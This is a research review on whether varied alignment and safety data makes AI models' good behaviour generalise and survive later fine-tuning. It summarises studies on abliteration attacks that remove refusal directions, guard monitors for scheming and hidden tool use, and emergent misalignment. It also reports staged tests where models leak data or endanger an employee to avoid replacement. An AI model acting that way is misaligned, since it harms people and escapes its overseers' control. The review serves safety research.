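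This design separates response variety from prompts and starting score better than the other experiments. But the experiment used one small model and very few prompts, and the effect of the attack changed considerably during training, so the choice of checkpoint matters. The model had also been through ordinary alignment training. An attacker might do better against varied refusals by removing several directions at once, but Labunets did not test this.

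The result bears on durability only indirectly. It is evidence that varied refusals spread alignment over more directions, which the curvature account does not rule out. But fine-tuning can move the weights in many directions at once, so a model that stays aligned after one direction is removed might still lose its alignment quickly under later training.

Labunets also compared the public checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. Removing the refusal direction had a much smaller effect after SFT than after DPO or RL, although the direction hardly changed between stages. Later stages of a developer's post-training may therefore make refusals easier to remove even while keeping the refusal rate high.

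### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed the structure of refusals. GPT-4o answered 4,289 harmful prompts with a neutral overview of the topic, then a refusal, then an ethical reason for it. The team added 5,711 harmless instructions and used the combined data to fine-tune three models that already refused harmful requests. The table gives the share of 550 harmful questions that each model refused before and after abliteration.

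| Model | Original, before | Original, after | Longer refusals, before | Longer refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 100% | 20.7% | 100% | 92.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100% | 96.7% |

The difference is very large, but the cause is uncertain. The original models received no extra training, so the comparison does not separate the effect of longer refusals from the effect of 4,289 more safety examples. A third set of models, trained on short refusals to the same prompts, would have separated them. The attack also did more damage to the models trained on longer refusals. In the smallest of these, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, where lower is better) rose from 26.7 to 49.5.

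These longer refusals all follow the same three-part plan, so they are not necessarily more varied than short ones. Their openings do vary, because each begins with the topic of the request. A refusal about forged emails, for example, starts by explaining email spoofing. By Labunets' account, these openings might explain much of the protection, and the length and the ethical reasons might matter little. Abu Shairah and colleagues credit the richer content, but their experiment changed the content and the openings together, so it cannot separate their effects.

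*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) varied the attacks used in training instead of the refusals. The method disturbs a model's activations in ways that would normally make it comply with harmful requests, and trains it to refuse anyway. Training on a small but varied selection of disturbances kept the benefit of training on the full set. Using a single targeted disturbance in each round left the model more vulnerable. The paper concludes that the range of failures covered matters more than the number of disturbances. Its tests again measured resistance to interventions on the activations, without training the model further.

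*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) has the most controlled change of wording, although it studies a separate problem, that of models refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. One version of its training data opened every refusal with the same stock sentence. Another used 15 different sentences, from formal to empathetic, and kept the explanation after each one unchanged. The varied wording reduced false refusals, but removing the refusal sentence and keeping only the explanation reduced them further. The stock and varied datasets differ almost only in how varied that opening sentence is, so giving the models trained on them the same later training would test the effect of wording on durability more cleanly than the four-dataset experiment did.

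## Experiments on whether diverse data makes learned behaviour carry over to new situations

Varied training data often helps a model apply what it has learned in new situations. The benefit tends to be largest when the training examples differ from each other in the same way that the new situation differs from them, or when one of the training tasks closely resembles the new task. Nearly all the controlled evidence comes from puzzles, mathematics and reasoning. In the main study with safety data, the models were classifiers trained to detect misbehaviour, and varied data improved their detection of some kinds of misbehaviour much more than others.

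### Why variety should help

A training set usually fits more than one rule. Suppose every harmful prompt in an alignment dataset is a direct question, such as how to pick a neighbour's lock, and the dataset also contains harmless questions for the model to answer. The rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful questions" both fit every example. They differ only when someone asks for the same information in another form, such as a scene in a story.

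If questions and stories were the only two forms, a rule would have to cover four cases. The dataset settles two of them, so four rules still fit:

| Rule | Harmful question | Harmless question | Harmful story | Harmless story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmful requests | refuse | answer | refuse | answer |
| Refuse harmful questions | refuse | answer | answer | answer |
| Refuse harmful questions and all stories | refuse | answer | refuse | refuse |
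| Refuse harmful questions and harmless stories | refuse | answer | answer | refuse |

Adding another thousand questions would eliminate none of the four rules. A single harmful story paired with a refusal would eliminate two of them, and a harmless story paired with an answer would eliminate a third. The harmless prompts therefore need as much variety as the harmful ones, or the model may learn to refuse anything in an unusual form.

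Real prompts come in more forms than any dataset can include, and training examples don't determine what a model should do with a form they leave out. Varied data may still help, because a rule that lists ten forms is more complicated than a rule that ignores form. If training favours simpler rules, a model trained on all ten forms should learn the general rule. Experiments can test whether training does favour simpler rules.

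### Testing which rule a model has learned

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuned models use the commands listed in the prompt or repeat the ones they saw in training. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 moves from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In training, the prompt always listed the same four commands: up, down, left and right. In the tests, the prompt renamed the commands, for example using 1 for up and 2 for down.

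They also built a "fake" version of the game, where the prompt listed new command names but the game accepted only the old ones. A model should do well on this version only if it ignores its instructions. In a second training set, the team replaced the command names in every example with random words and explained those words in the prompt. The table shows Qwen's success rates.

| Command names in training | Original names | New names | Fake version | Hardest puzzles |
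|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 98% | 0% | 93% | 19% |
| Different in each example | 91% | 84–92% | 0% | 9% |

Qwen had learned to ignore the instructions when the names were fixed and to read them when the names varied. Llama's results were similar. The team reported the checkpoint with the best average score on the tests, which inflates every result but could hardly produce a difference this large.

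Variety in the names did not help with larger grids or extra boxes. Qwen improved on the hardest puzzles only when the training examples also included worked-out reasoning. With both, its success rate rose to 40%. A card game gave a similar result. Llama learned the game with jacks, queens and kings worth 10 points each, and failed completely when the prompt made them worth 5. Training with several different values raised its success rate to 64%, but it reached only 10% when the cards were worth 12, which was outside the range used in training.

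By analogy, an alignment dataset with many phrasings of the same few requests might teach a model to refuse those requests in any phrasing, but do little to make it refuse new kinds of harmful requests.

### The number of tasks and the distance between them

In *Only-IF*, an early controlled experiment, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) tested how many different instructions a model must be trained on before it can follow new ones. They trained small models to apply replacement rules to strings of letters. For example, given the rule that "iss" becomes "art", the model should turn "mississippi" into "martissippi". Every training set had a million examples, so sets with more rules had fewer examples of each. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules failed on new ones, regardless of the number of examples per rule, while models trained on more than 1,000 succeeded.

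The type of rule also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on 500 or fewer rules of one restricted form, such as strings of repeated letters, the models never learned to apply less restricted rules. Models trained on more rules, or on a mixture of several restricted forms, did better.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, separated the number of tasks from the distance between them. They trained small transformers to predict the next output after seeing up to 50 input-output pairs generated by a hidden vector of ten weights. Each task had its own weight vector. These vectors all had the same length, so each was a point on a sphere in ten dimensions, and the angle between two points measured how different the tasks were. The training tasks came from a cap around one point on the sphere.

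When the cap extended less than about 120° from its centre, the models did well only on tasks inside it. With a wider cap they did well everywhere, even on tasks almost opposite the centre. Noise in the data raised the threshold to about 135°.

In ten dimensions, a cap of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere and a cap of 135° covers more than 99%, so the models generalised fully only when a small part of the task space was missing from training. Tasks in that part could still be as much as 60° from the nearest training task.

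The team also varied the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on very few tasks memorised them. Models trained on many tasks from a small cap could solve new tasks from that cap, but only those trained on many tasks from a wide cap could solve tasks from the whole sphere. If alignment data behaves similarly, a model trained on thousands of different requests about fraud could learn to refuse every request about fraud but still help with stalking.

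*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) offers some theoretical support. It proves that training on varied tasks can make the error negligible even on a task that the training distribution could never produce. In its analysis, variety speeds up learning only if the tasks share some structure.

### Larger models and conflicting results

In *RLVE* (2025), Zeng, Ivison and colleagues tested how the number of tasks used in reinforcement learning affects performance on new tasks. They trained four language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, using the same training set-up each time. Each environment was a program that generated one kind of problem, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checked the answers. Accuracy on 50 other environments rose with the number of training environments for all four models. A shortage of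 data cannot explain the difference, because a single environment can generate unlimited problems.

However, Zeng and colleagues picked the training and test environments from the same collection of 400, so a larger training set was more likely to contain an environment closely similar to any given test environment.

Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* that including a closely related task in training can greatly improve performance on a new one. They trained small transformers on up to 16 integer tasks, for 20,000 steps regardless of the number of tasks, then gave them 20 examples of a new task, finding the number before a given one. Models trained on four tasks reached 0.3% accuracy, and models trained on eight reached 72%. But the eight tasks, unlike the four, included finding the number after a given one. Without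 that task, accuracy fell to 17%.

Going from eight tasks to 16 lowered accuracy to 21%, even though the larger set included the earlier eight. Each task now had half as many training examples, but doubling the training raised accuracy only to 36%. The models trained on 16 tasks had richer internal representations, but these did not reliably lead to better performance. A simple linear readout of their activations explained 37% of the variation in properties they had not been trained on, compared with 20% after training on one task.

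Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, also found that adding types of environment did not always improve performance and sometimes lowered it. They trained agents on tasks that required looking at images, and kept the total computation fixed. The table shows the scores of a 4-billion-parameter model in environments it had not seen.

| Training environments | One-step tasks | Multi-step tasks |
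|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 picked evenly across human-labelled categories | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 picked to cover many abilities without conflict | 21.0 | 12.2 |

Two environments conflict when they push the model's weights in opposite directions. When Zhu and colleagues dropped the check for conflict, their method still selected environments that covered every core ability, but the multi-step score fell to 6.8. Conflict was a larger problem with images than with text. Training one model on a mixture of environments, instead of a separate model for each, reduced performance by 10.7% with images and by 1.3% when text descriptions replaced them. This may be why Zeng and colleagues, who used text, saw steady gains.

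*Forge* (2026) concludes that task diversity drives generalisation more than data quantity does, based partly on a score of 53.6 after training on ten tasks and 53.0 after training on three. The ten-task model notably matched the three-task model with less than a third as much data per task, but a gain of 0.6 points is weak evidence that variety made it better. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) reports better results on unfamiliar mathematics after training on 20,000 problems from four environments than on 25,000 programming-contest problems. The four-environment problems were synthetic and the contest problems were real, so the number of environments was not the only difference.

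### What the diversity measures capture

Counting tasks doesn't show how much they differ, since two tasks that sort a list in different ways count the same as one sorting task and one Sudoku task. Zhu and colleagues instead used GPT-5 to break recorded attempts at each task into steps, and identified 72 core abilities. Their results suggest that the categories people assign to tasks may not match the differences that matter for training.

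*Prismatic Synthesis* (2025) measures diversity with gradients. Two examples count as different if they would change the model's weights in different directions, even if their wording is similar. The measure, G-Vendi, is the exponential of an entropy, so it effectively counts the distinct directions in a dataset. A set spread evenly over 20 unrelated directions would score 20, however many examples it had. G-Vendi predicted how well models reasoned on new problems much better than earlier measures did.

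Other measures work from the text or its meaning. Yang and colleagues' NovelSum metric combines the distances between examples with how densely they are packed. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) uses distinct-n, which counts how many of the n-word sequences in a dataset are unique. It found that highly varied synthetic data can still harm a model if the data is too unlike real examples.

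A gradient-based measure of diversity seems the most promising for refusals, because reworded refusals may all change the weights in nearly the same way. However, *Prismatic Synthesis* tested this measure only on reasoning.

### Monitors that face unfamiliar failures

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) studied diversity in safety data directly in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained guard models, which read a conversation and estimate the probability that it is unsafe. The basic training set had about 85,000 labelled conversations and deliberately excluded seven kinds of failure. They set each guard model's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. A guard model based on Gemma 2 9B caught 91% of unsafe conversations of the kinds included in training, but an average of 31% across the seven excluded kinds.

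The team then added some of the missing failures to the training data and tested the monitors on others. Monitors could improve on this test simply because a failure added to training resembled the one being tested. For example, training on one kind of deception about software tools made monitors better at detecting another. To account for this, Feng and colleagues compared two arrangements. In the "union", they trained six monitors, each with a different additional kind of failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. In the "all-but-one" arrangement, they trained a single monitor on all six kinds. Both arrangements benefit from resemblances between failures, so if the single monitor catches more, the improvement must come from training on the six kinds together.

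| Failure left out of training (Gemma 2 9B) | Basic monitor | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that bypass refusals | 46% | 69% | 61% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 1% | 28% | 31% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 3% | 24% | 41% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Scheming (hidden harmful plans) | 37% | 58% | 82% |
| Extreme flattery | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Trying to control the user | 83% | 91% | 89% |

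Feng and colleagues repeated this with six base models. With all six, the all-but-one monitor caught more scheming than the union, by 5 to 34 percentage points, but fewer attempts to control the user, by up to 15 points. With five of the six, it also did worse on prompts that bypass refusals. Results for the other failures varied between models. They conclude that diversity helps with some unfamiliar failures but cannot be relied on.

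The comparison probably puts the all-but-one monitor at a disadvantage. If six separate monitors each flag 1% of safe conversations, together they could flag up to 6%, which gives them more chances to catch unsafe ones. A fairer comparison is with the best of the six, which has the same false-alarm rate as the all-but-one monitor. The all-but-one monitor still did better on scheming in all six models, but on attempts to control the user it did better in three and worse in three. It was also trained on more unsafe examples than any separate monitor, so some of its gains may come from the amount of data.

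The result may not hold for assistants, because a guard model only has to recognise bad behaviour, while an assistant has to avoid producing it. Anthropic's work with varied environments and OpenAI's single-domain result are more directly relevant to assistants.

### Whether variety also spreads bad behaviour

Emergent misalignment is an unwelcome case of carry-over in which training on one narrow kind of bad example changes behaviour on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025 by training a model on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three proposals: fine-tuning may strengthen a harmful persona the model already had, the model may respond to the intent implied by the examples, or the effect may come from the training process itself.

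To test whether variety spreads the behaviour further, researchers can vary the number of unique examples while keeping the number of training steps fixed. They might train one model once on 6,000 insecure programs, and another 12 times on 500 of them. The second model would probably learn its examples sooner, so it would spend more of its training past that point. This matters because Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and it appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. The extra training could therefore make the less varied set look more harmful, and hide any tendency of variety to spread the behaviour.

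Adding good examples from other settings has a clearer effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes experiments that mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary test questions less than 0.4% of the time. With a system prompt about coding, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22% when insecure code made up 20% of the mixture.

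This is the same problem as with the questions and stories. The harmless conversations eliminated the rule "behave badly" but left "behave badly when coding", so the bad behaviour remained in coding contexts. A test without the coding prompt would have missed it.

How far bad behaviour spreads also depends on the model and the type of example. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that datasets of bad medical, sports and financial advice cluster together and lie far from insecure code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. Some of the pattern therefore exists before fine-tuning, however varied the bad examples are.

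### From carry-over to durability

Evidence that diverse alignment data helps good behaviour carry over to new situations does not by itself show that the behaviour will last. One premise of the argument that it will last is that diverse data teaches a general rule. The Sokoban experiment supports this for features that vary in training, but the monitor study suggests that it is less dependable for safety. A second premise, that a model with a general rule behaves well in more situations, is true almost by definition. A third is that later training usually covers only a few situations. This is often true, since a customer's data may consist entirely of medical questions.

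The conclusion also requires that later training in a few situations leave the rule intact in all the others. None of the experiments on carry-over tests this, because they stop before any later training. Barreto and colleagues offer some indirect support, having found that moderation decisions tended to survive when the new examples had little influence on them. But a rule may be general because many situations depend on the same weights, in which case a change made in one situation would affect the rest. Later training might then overwrite the general rule all at once, rather than having to overwrite ten separate habits one at a time. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow data can change behaviour this broadly.

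In the Sokoban experiment, the models also lost a general skill when they were fine-tuned with fixed command names. Early in fine-tuning, they mostly used the new command names when the prompt told them to, an ability they must have brought from their earlier and far more varied training. They quickly stopped doing so as Lin and colleagues continued training with fixed names. When the names changed from one example to the next, the models still followed them at the end of fine-tuning, so the variety of the later data preserved the skill.

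## Experiments that put alignment data into pretraining

Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to pretraining can make a model choose better actions, and in the largest public experiment most of that improvement remained after SFT and DPO. In other experiments it faded after a few thousand fine-tuning examples. The content of the documents and when they are added to training both affect how much of the improvement remains. Whether their variety matters is mostly unknown, because the researchers who used varied documents did not train a matching model on uniform ones.

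### Documents about AI behaviour throughout pretraining

Tice and colleagues suspected that a model learns from its training data how AI systems tend to behave, and then behaves that way itself. To test this, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model got the ordinary data. For another, they removed nearly all text about AI. Two more got the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents. One of these models got documents that showed AI systems behaving well, and the other got documents that showed them behaving badly.

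The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The team had written documents about 2,671 of the scenarios, with an average of about 2,800 versions of each in which the AI behaved well, and none about the other 1,503. Before any SFT, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time in the scenarios with documents, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. In the scenarios without documents, the rates were 40% and 6%, so the second model had not simply memorised the answers. But a single model wrote all the questions in the same two-choice format, so even the new scenarios were fairly close to the old ones.

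Removing text about AI also helped, though less. It lowered the rate from 45% to 31%.

### What remained after SFT and DPO

The team then gave every model the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. The table also includes two models trained on the good examples only late in training, one during midtraining and the other on an extra billion tokens after midtraining, half of which were good examples.

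| Added documents | Before SFT and DPO | After, told it is an AI assistant | After, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% | 13.8% |
| Good examples after midtraining | 0.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |

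The earlier test told the models only that they were AIs, so the middle column of results is the fairest comparison with it. By that comparison, all three models trained on good examples got worse. Tice and colleagues blame a mismatch in the safety data. Their documents concerned deception, power-seeking and similar risks, whereas the safety examples in SFT and DPO mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information. They did not test this explanation by repeating the SFT with better-matched examples. The models that started worst improved and those that started best got worse, so another possible explanation is that SFT and DPO pull every model towards a similar level.

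Spreading the good examples across pretraining and midtraining seems to have made their effect more durable, but the experiment gives little reason to think that spreading them out is better in itself. That model's rate rose by about 3 points, compared with 14 for each of the late-exposure models. However, it also saw about 11 times as many tokens of the good examples (5.5 billion against 500 million), and it had less improvement to lose because its rate started at 9.2%. It ended only 2 points better than the model that saw the examples after midtraining, and the two were equal with the fuller system prompt. Each condition also had only one training run.

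The timing of the bad examples had a stranger effect. A model trained on them throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the ordinary model, but one trained on them only in midtraining or afterwards ended up worse, at about 47%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target. However, the model with early exposure had already started to improve during midtraining, while it was still being trained on bad examples, and they could not explain why.

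### Later fine-tuning

To see whether harmless later training would undo the effect, the team fine-tuned the finished models on 1.86 million conversations, about 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Misalignment rates barely moved in any of the models. Because the models trained without the documents were just as stable, this doesn't show that the documents made alignment more durable. It is also weak evidence against the elasticity theory, which predicts a return to the pretrained state. The model with good examples was already well behaved in that state, so returning to it would hardly have changed its misalignment rate.

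The result was clearer when the team fine-tuned four of the models on harmful datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. All four models developed emergent misalignment on all three datasets, and no kind of pretraining consistently reduced it.

Before SFT, the good examples had also lowered scores for manipulative and psychopathic traits on a multiple-choice personality questionnaire, but SFT and DPO removed most of the differences between the models.

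### Documents in different formats

Tice and colleagues did not compare their mix of document formats with a single format. Their closest test used two sets of stories. One consisted of public-domain novels rewritten to include a steadfast AI companion, such as one who travels with Huckleberry Finn. The other contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous character in many different places, periods and conflicts, with a special token in place of the character's name.

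Both sets of stories reduced misalignment much less than the main documents did. Format alone cannot explain the difference, because the content also differed. The main documents described AI systems facing the same dilemmas used in the test, while many of the stories' tokens were plot and scenery. The variety of settings in the second set did not make up for this. When the team addressed the model by the special token instead of as an AI, it behaved better than the ordinary model, so it had learned something from the stories but associated it with a different character.

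It is also unclear how many models wrote the main documents. The paper's main text lists six, but the appendix on document generation lists only two. This experiment therefore cannot show whether having several sources helps.

### Six versions of the last 500 million tokens

Lu and colleagues tested durability more directly by changing only the last part of pretraining. They made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had trained on about 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source, then gave all six the same SFT on 100,000 examples and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs. The SFT data taught refusal, and the DPO data rewarded general helpfulness. They defined erosion as the share of harmful requests refused after SFT minus the share refused after DPO, $E=R_{\mathrm{SFT}}-R_{\mathrm{DPO}}$. A model's protection is the erosion of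 the model trained on general web text minus its own erosion.

After SFT, the web model refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the model trained on safety text refused 88.2%. The table shows how many percentage points each lost under DPO, averaged over three runs. It also includes a model that skipped the extra 500 million tokens. AdvBench and XSTest are public collections of test prompts. The team removed requests that also appeared in the safety text.

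| Harmful requests | No extra tokens | Web text | Safety text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The safety model started slightly lower and finished higher, so its advantage must come from a smaller drop. XSTest accounts for about two-thirds of the average advantage, but the safety model had an advantage on all three sets. A separate classifier that identifies refusals by meaning gave similar results to the phrase search used for the main figures.

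The safety model also retained more refusal than the web model when RL replaced DPO. After RL training to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, both models reached an accuracy of about 59%, but the web model lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety model 6.1. With a different arithmetic task, the losses were 18.2 and 10.5 points. In a repeat of the DPO experiment on Pythia 1B, from another family of models, the web model lost 25.3 points and the safety model 10.5, although the safety model started almost 5 points lower.

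### Content and timing, not variety

The six sources differed in content and in how much distinct text they contained. The team repeated any source that had fewer than 500 million tokens.

| Last 500 million tokens | Distinct tokens available | Protection compared with web text |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | 16.7 billion | (baseline) |
| Filtered web text | 635 million | None |
| Writing on norms and AI conduct | 396 million | Inconsistent |
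| Safety text | 219 million | 8.2 points on average |
| Mathematical web text | 440 million | None |
| Synthetic educational text | 1.05 billion | Strong on XSTest, weak on AdvBench |

The safety text gave the most consistent protection, although it had the fewest distinct tokens of the six. A single pass through its 219 million tokens gave most of the same protection, so repetition was not the cause. General web text covers far more subjects, so it should have done best if protecting refusal depended on the variety of the last tokens.

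Although small, the safety collection could still have been varied, since its text came from six datasets. But the number of sources does not explain the difference either, because the writing on norms came from seven sources and gave no consistent protection. Lu and colleagues' experiment supports an effect of content, but it does not show whether more varied safety text would have worked even better, because they never compared a varied safety collection with a uniform one of the same size.

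They attribute the protection to the combination of harmful scenarios and criticism of unsafe answers. The safety text contained many unsafe drafts followed by critiques or revisions, while the writing on norms contained more stock refusal language. This explanation does not easily account for the synthetic educational text, which has no obvious connection with refusal. After DPO, the model trained on that text refused about as often as the safety model, and the difference was not statistically significant.

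Timing had a large effect. In another experiment, the team gave two models the same filtered web text and safety text in opposite orders. Averaged over the three sets of requests, refusal fell by about 21 points in the model that saw safety text last and about 36 in the model that saw it first. Safety text followed by 500 million tokens of web text therefore gave no protection. Tice and colleagues also found that good examples after midtraining left the model better behaved than the same number during it. That comparison is less controlled, because the later examples were also more concentrated and came with extra training.

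Nobody knows what the safety text changed inside the model. DPO moved the weights of the safety and web models by almost exactly the same amount, so a smaller weight change does not explain why the safety model kept its refusals. The direction in activation space that controls refusal did not clearly distinguish the two models either.

### How far the protection extends

Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment from later checkpoints of the same OLMo model and found that the effect shrank when the same 500 million tokens made up a smaller share of training.

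| Tokens before the final 500 million | Share of earlier training | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

(These figures include the overlapping requests, which is why the first is a little above 8.2.) The 3-point result varied so much between runs that it could easily be zero. Later checkpoints are also better trained, so they might lose less refusal for other reasons. To check this, the team went back to the 49-billion-token checkpoint and used less safety text. Using 50 million tokens of it still gave clear protection, but using 5 million gave almost none.

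If the share of training matters, a 4-trillion-token run at 1% would need 40 billion tokens of safety text. A developer would have to repeat the existing 219 million tokens more than 180 times or generate much more text. Variety would then be a practical concern, as it was not in the small experiment, because that much repetition might stop working and the generated text might be too similar.

However, the safety model also refused more harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and scored 0.9 points lower on four tests of general ability. When a classifier scored answers for harmfulness instead of refusal, the difference between the models was weak at most. The safety text seems to have done more to preserve a general tendency to refuse than an ability to recognise harm. On Pythia, the two models refused equal shares of the harmless requests, so the extra refusals may be avoidable.

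### Model spec midtraining

A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote many synthetic documents discussing a spec's rules and the reasons for them, and trained a pretrained model on these documents. They then fine-tuned the model on example conversations to follow the spec. The documents were meant to steer the model towards the intended rule when the examples fit several.

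Their main demonstration used fine-tuning conversations in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. These conversations could teach a model to like affordable things, to like American things, or just to prefer certain cheeses. The team trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained the preference by affordability and another on documents that explained it by attachment to America. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

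A more practical test placed a model in staged scenarios as a company's email agent, where it learns that it may be replaced and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent it. Documents and fine-tuning together lowered the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen 2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3 32B. Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning, without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%, respectively. The advantage of including the documents shrank with more fine-tuning data, and with up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without them.

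Li and colleagues describe their documents as diverse but did not vary their diversity. They instead varied the spec, expanding the same five rules into a version that explained the values behind each rule and another, of equal length, that split each rule into many narrower ones. Both versions led to fewer harmful actions than the plain rules, with equal amounts of training data. The version with narrower rules covered more situations, so this is some evidence that broader content helps good behaviour generalise. Explanations did more to stop models from twisting their own safety rules to justify harm, which Qwen 2.5 did in 20% of cases with the plain rules, 12% with the narrower rules and 2% with the explanations. None of these comparisons involved further training, so they don't measure durability.

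### Conflicting examples in fine-tuning

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how well the effect of such documents holds up. They first repeated the cheese experiment on six models to see whether documents and cheese conversations together did more than the sum of their separate effects. They tested two sets of values per model, and of the twelve comparisons, six showed a clear extra effect, one a marginal effect and five none. In several cases, the documents alone shifted a model's preferences about as much as documents and conversations together.

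They then repeated the email-agent experiment, replacing some of the good fine-tuning conversations with bad ones. For Qwen 2.5 trained on the documents, the rate of harmful actions was 6% with no bad conversations, 31% when 2% were bad, and 67% when 20% were bad, the same as in the original model. Without the documents, the rate was 44% with no bad conversations and 65% when 2% were bad. At 2%, the model trained on the documents still did much better, but its rate had risen by 25 points, compared with 21 for the other model. The documents therefore lowered the initial rate but didn't slow its rise, although the other model was already close to 67%, which may have limited how much worse it could get. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80% of the conversations were bad.

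The original researchers had run a similar test and found a gentler decline in alignment. Baines and colleagues noticed that the curve from that test started at about 50% harmful actions with no bad conversations, which left it less room to rise, although the same condition scored 5% elsewhere in the original paper. They rescored the released model and got 3%, which suggests that the gentle decline was misleading.

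Their own main experiment is set in an invented world where AI clerks assign ships' crews to trading runs. The clerks can either follow a charter that shares out work fairly or hire the cheapest crew. The team trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of documents about one kind of clerk or the other. They then fine-tuned the copies on 8,192 assignments in which both approaches gave the same answer, and tested them on cases where the answers differed.

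| Fine-tuning data | Charter documents: followed the charter | Profit documents: chose the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|
| Both approaches always agree | 90% | 92% |
| 2% of examples favour the other approach | 13% | 46% |

Changing 164 examples reversed the effect of training on 190 million tokens. In ordinary conversation, the altered charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

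Four models wrote these documents, which included 68 types, such as manuals, incident reports, oral histories and newspaper articles, across 36 subject areas. Variety in format and source did not make the lesson hard to override, although a uniform set, which the team did not try, might have done even worse. Smaller collections contained fewer document types, so size and variety increased together, but neither mattered nearly as much as the mix of fine-tuning examples.

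The effect was also weaker when later training used RL without written reasoning instead of SFT. In a Gemma model trained on ambiguous assignments, the charter documents raised charter-following by 8 points under this form of RL, compared with 34 points under SFT.

### Lessons that fade without practice

Later training can also weaken what a model has learned from documents, even if it never openly argues for the opposite. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, "Python 4", and trained models on documents describing its rules. They then fine-tuned the models on programs that demonstrated four of the rules but not another four. When tested on the four omitted rules, GLM-4.5-Air used them 75% of the time before fine-tuning and 50% after the longer of two fine-tuning runs. When the model was trained on about a fifth as many document tokens, its rate fell from 41% to 11%. Both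 versions lost a similar number of percentage points, but the one trained on more document tokens kept a much larger share of what it had learned.

The team's charter experiments suggest that models learn a rule better from documents that apply it to specific cases. Even when all the fine-tuning examples followed the charter, training GLM-4.5-Air on documents about two clauses that the examples didn't cover raised correct use of those clauses only from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when the documents described the clauses without working through any cases. Worked examples of a principle may therefore be more useful than descriptions of it in many formats.

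In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that a value can fade under unrelated training. They taught Llama 3.1 8B compassion for animals using either about 3,000 documents or a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They scored the resulting models on 26 questions about animal welfare, then continued training them on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

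| Later examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

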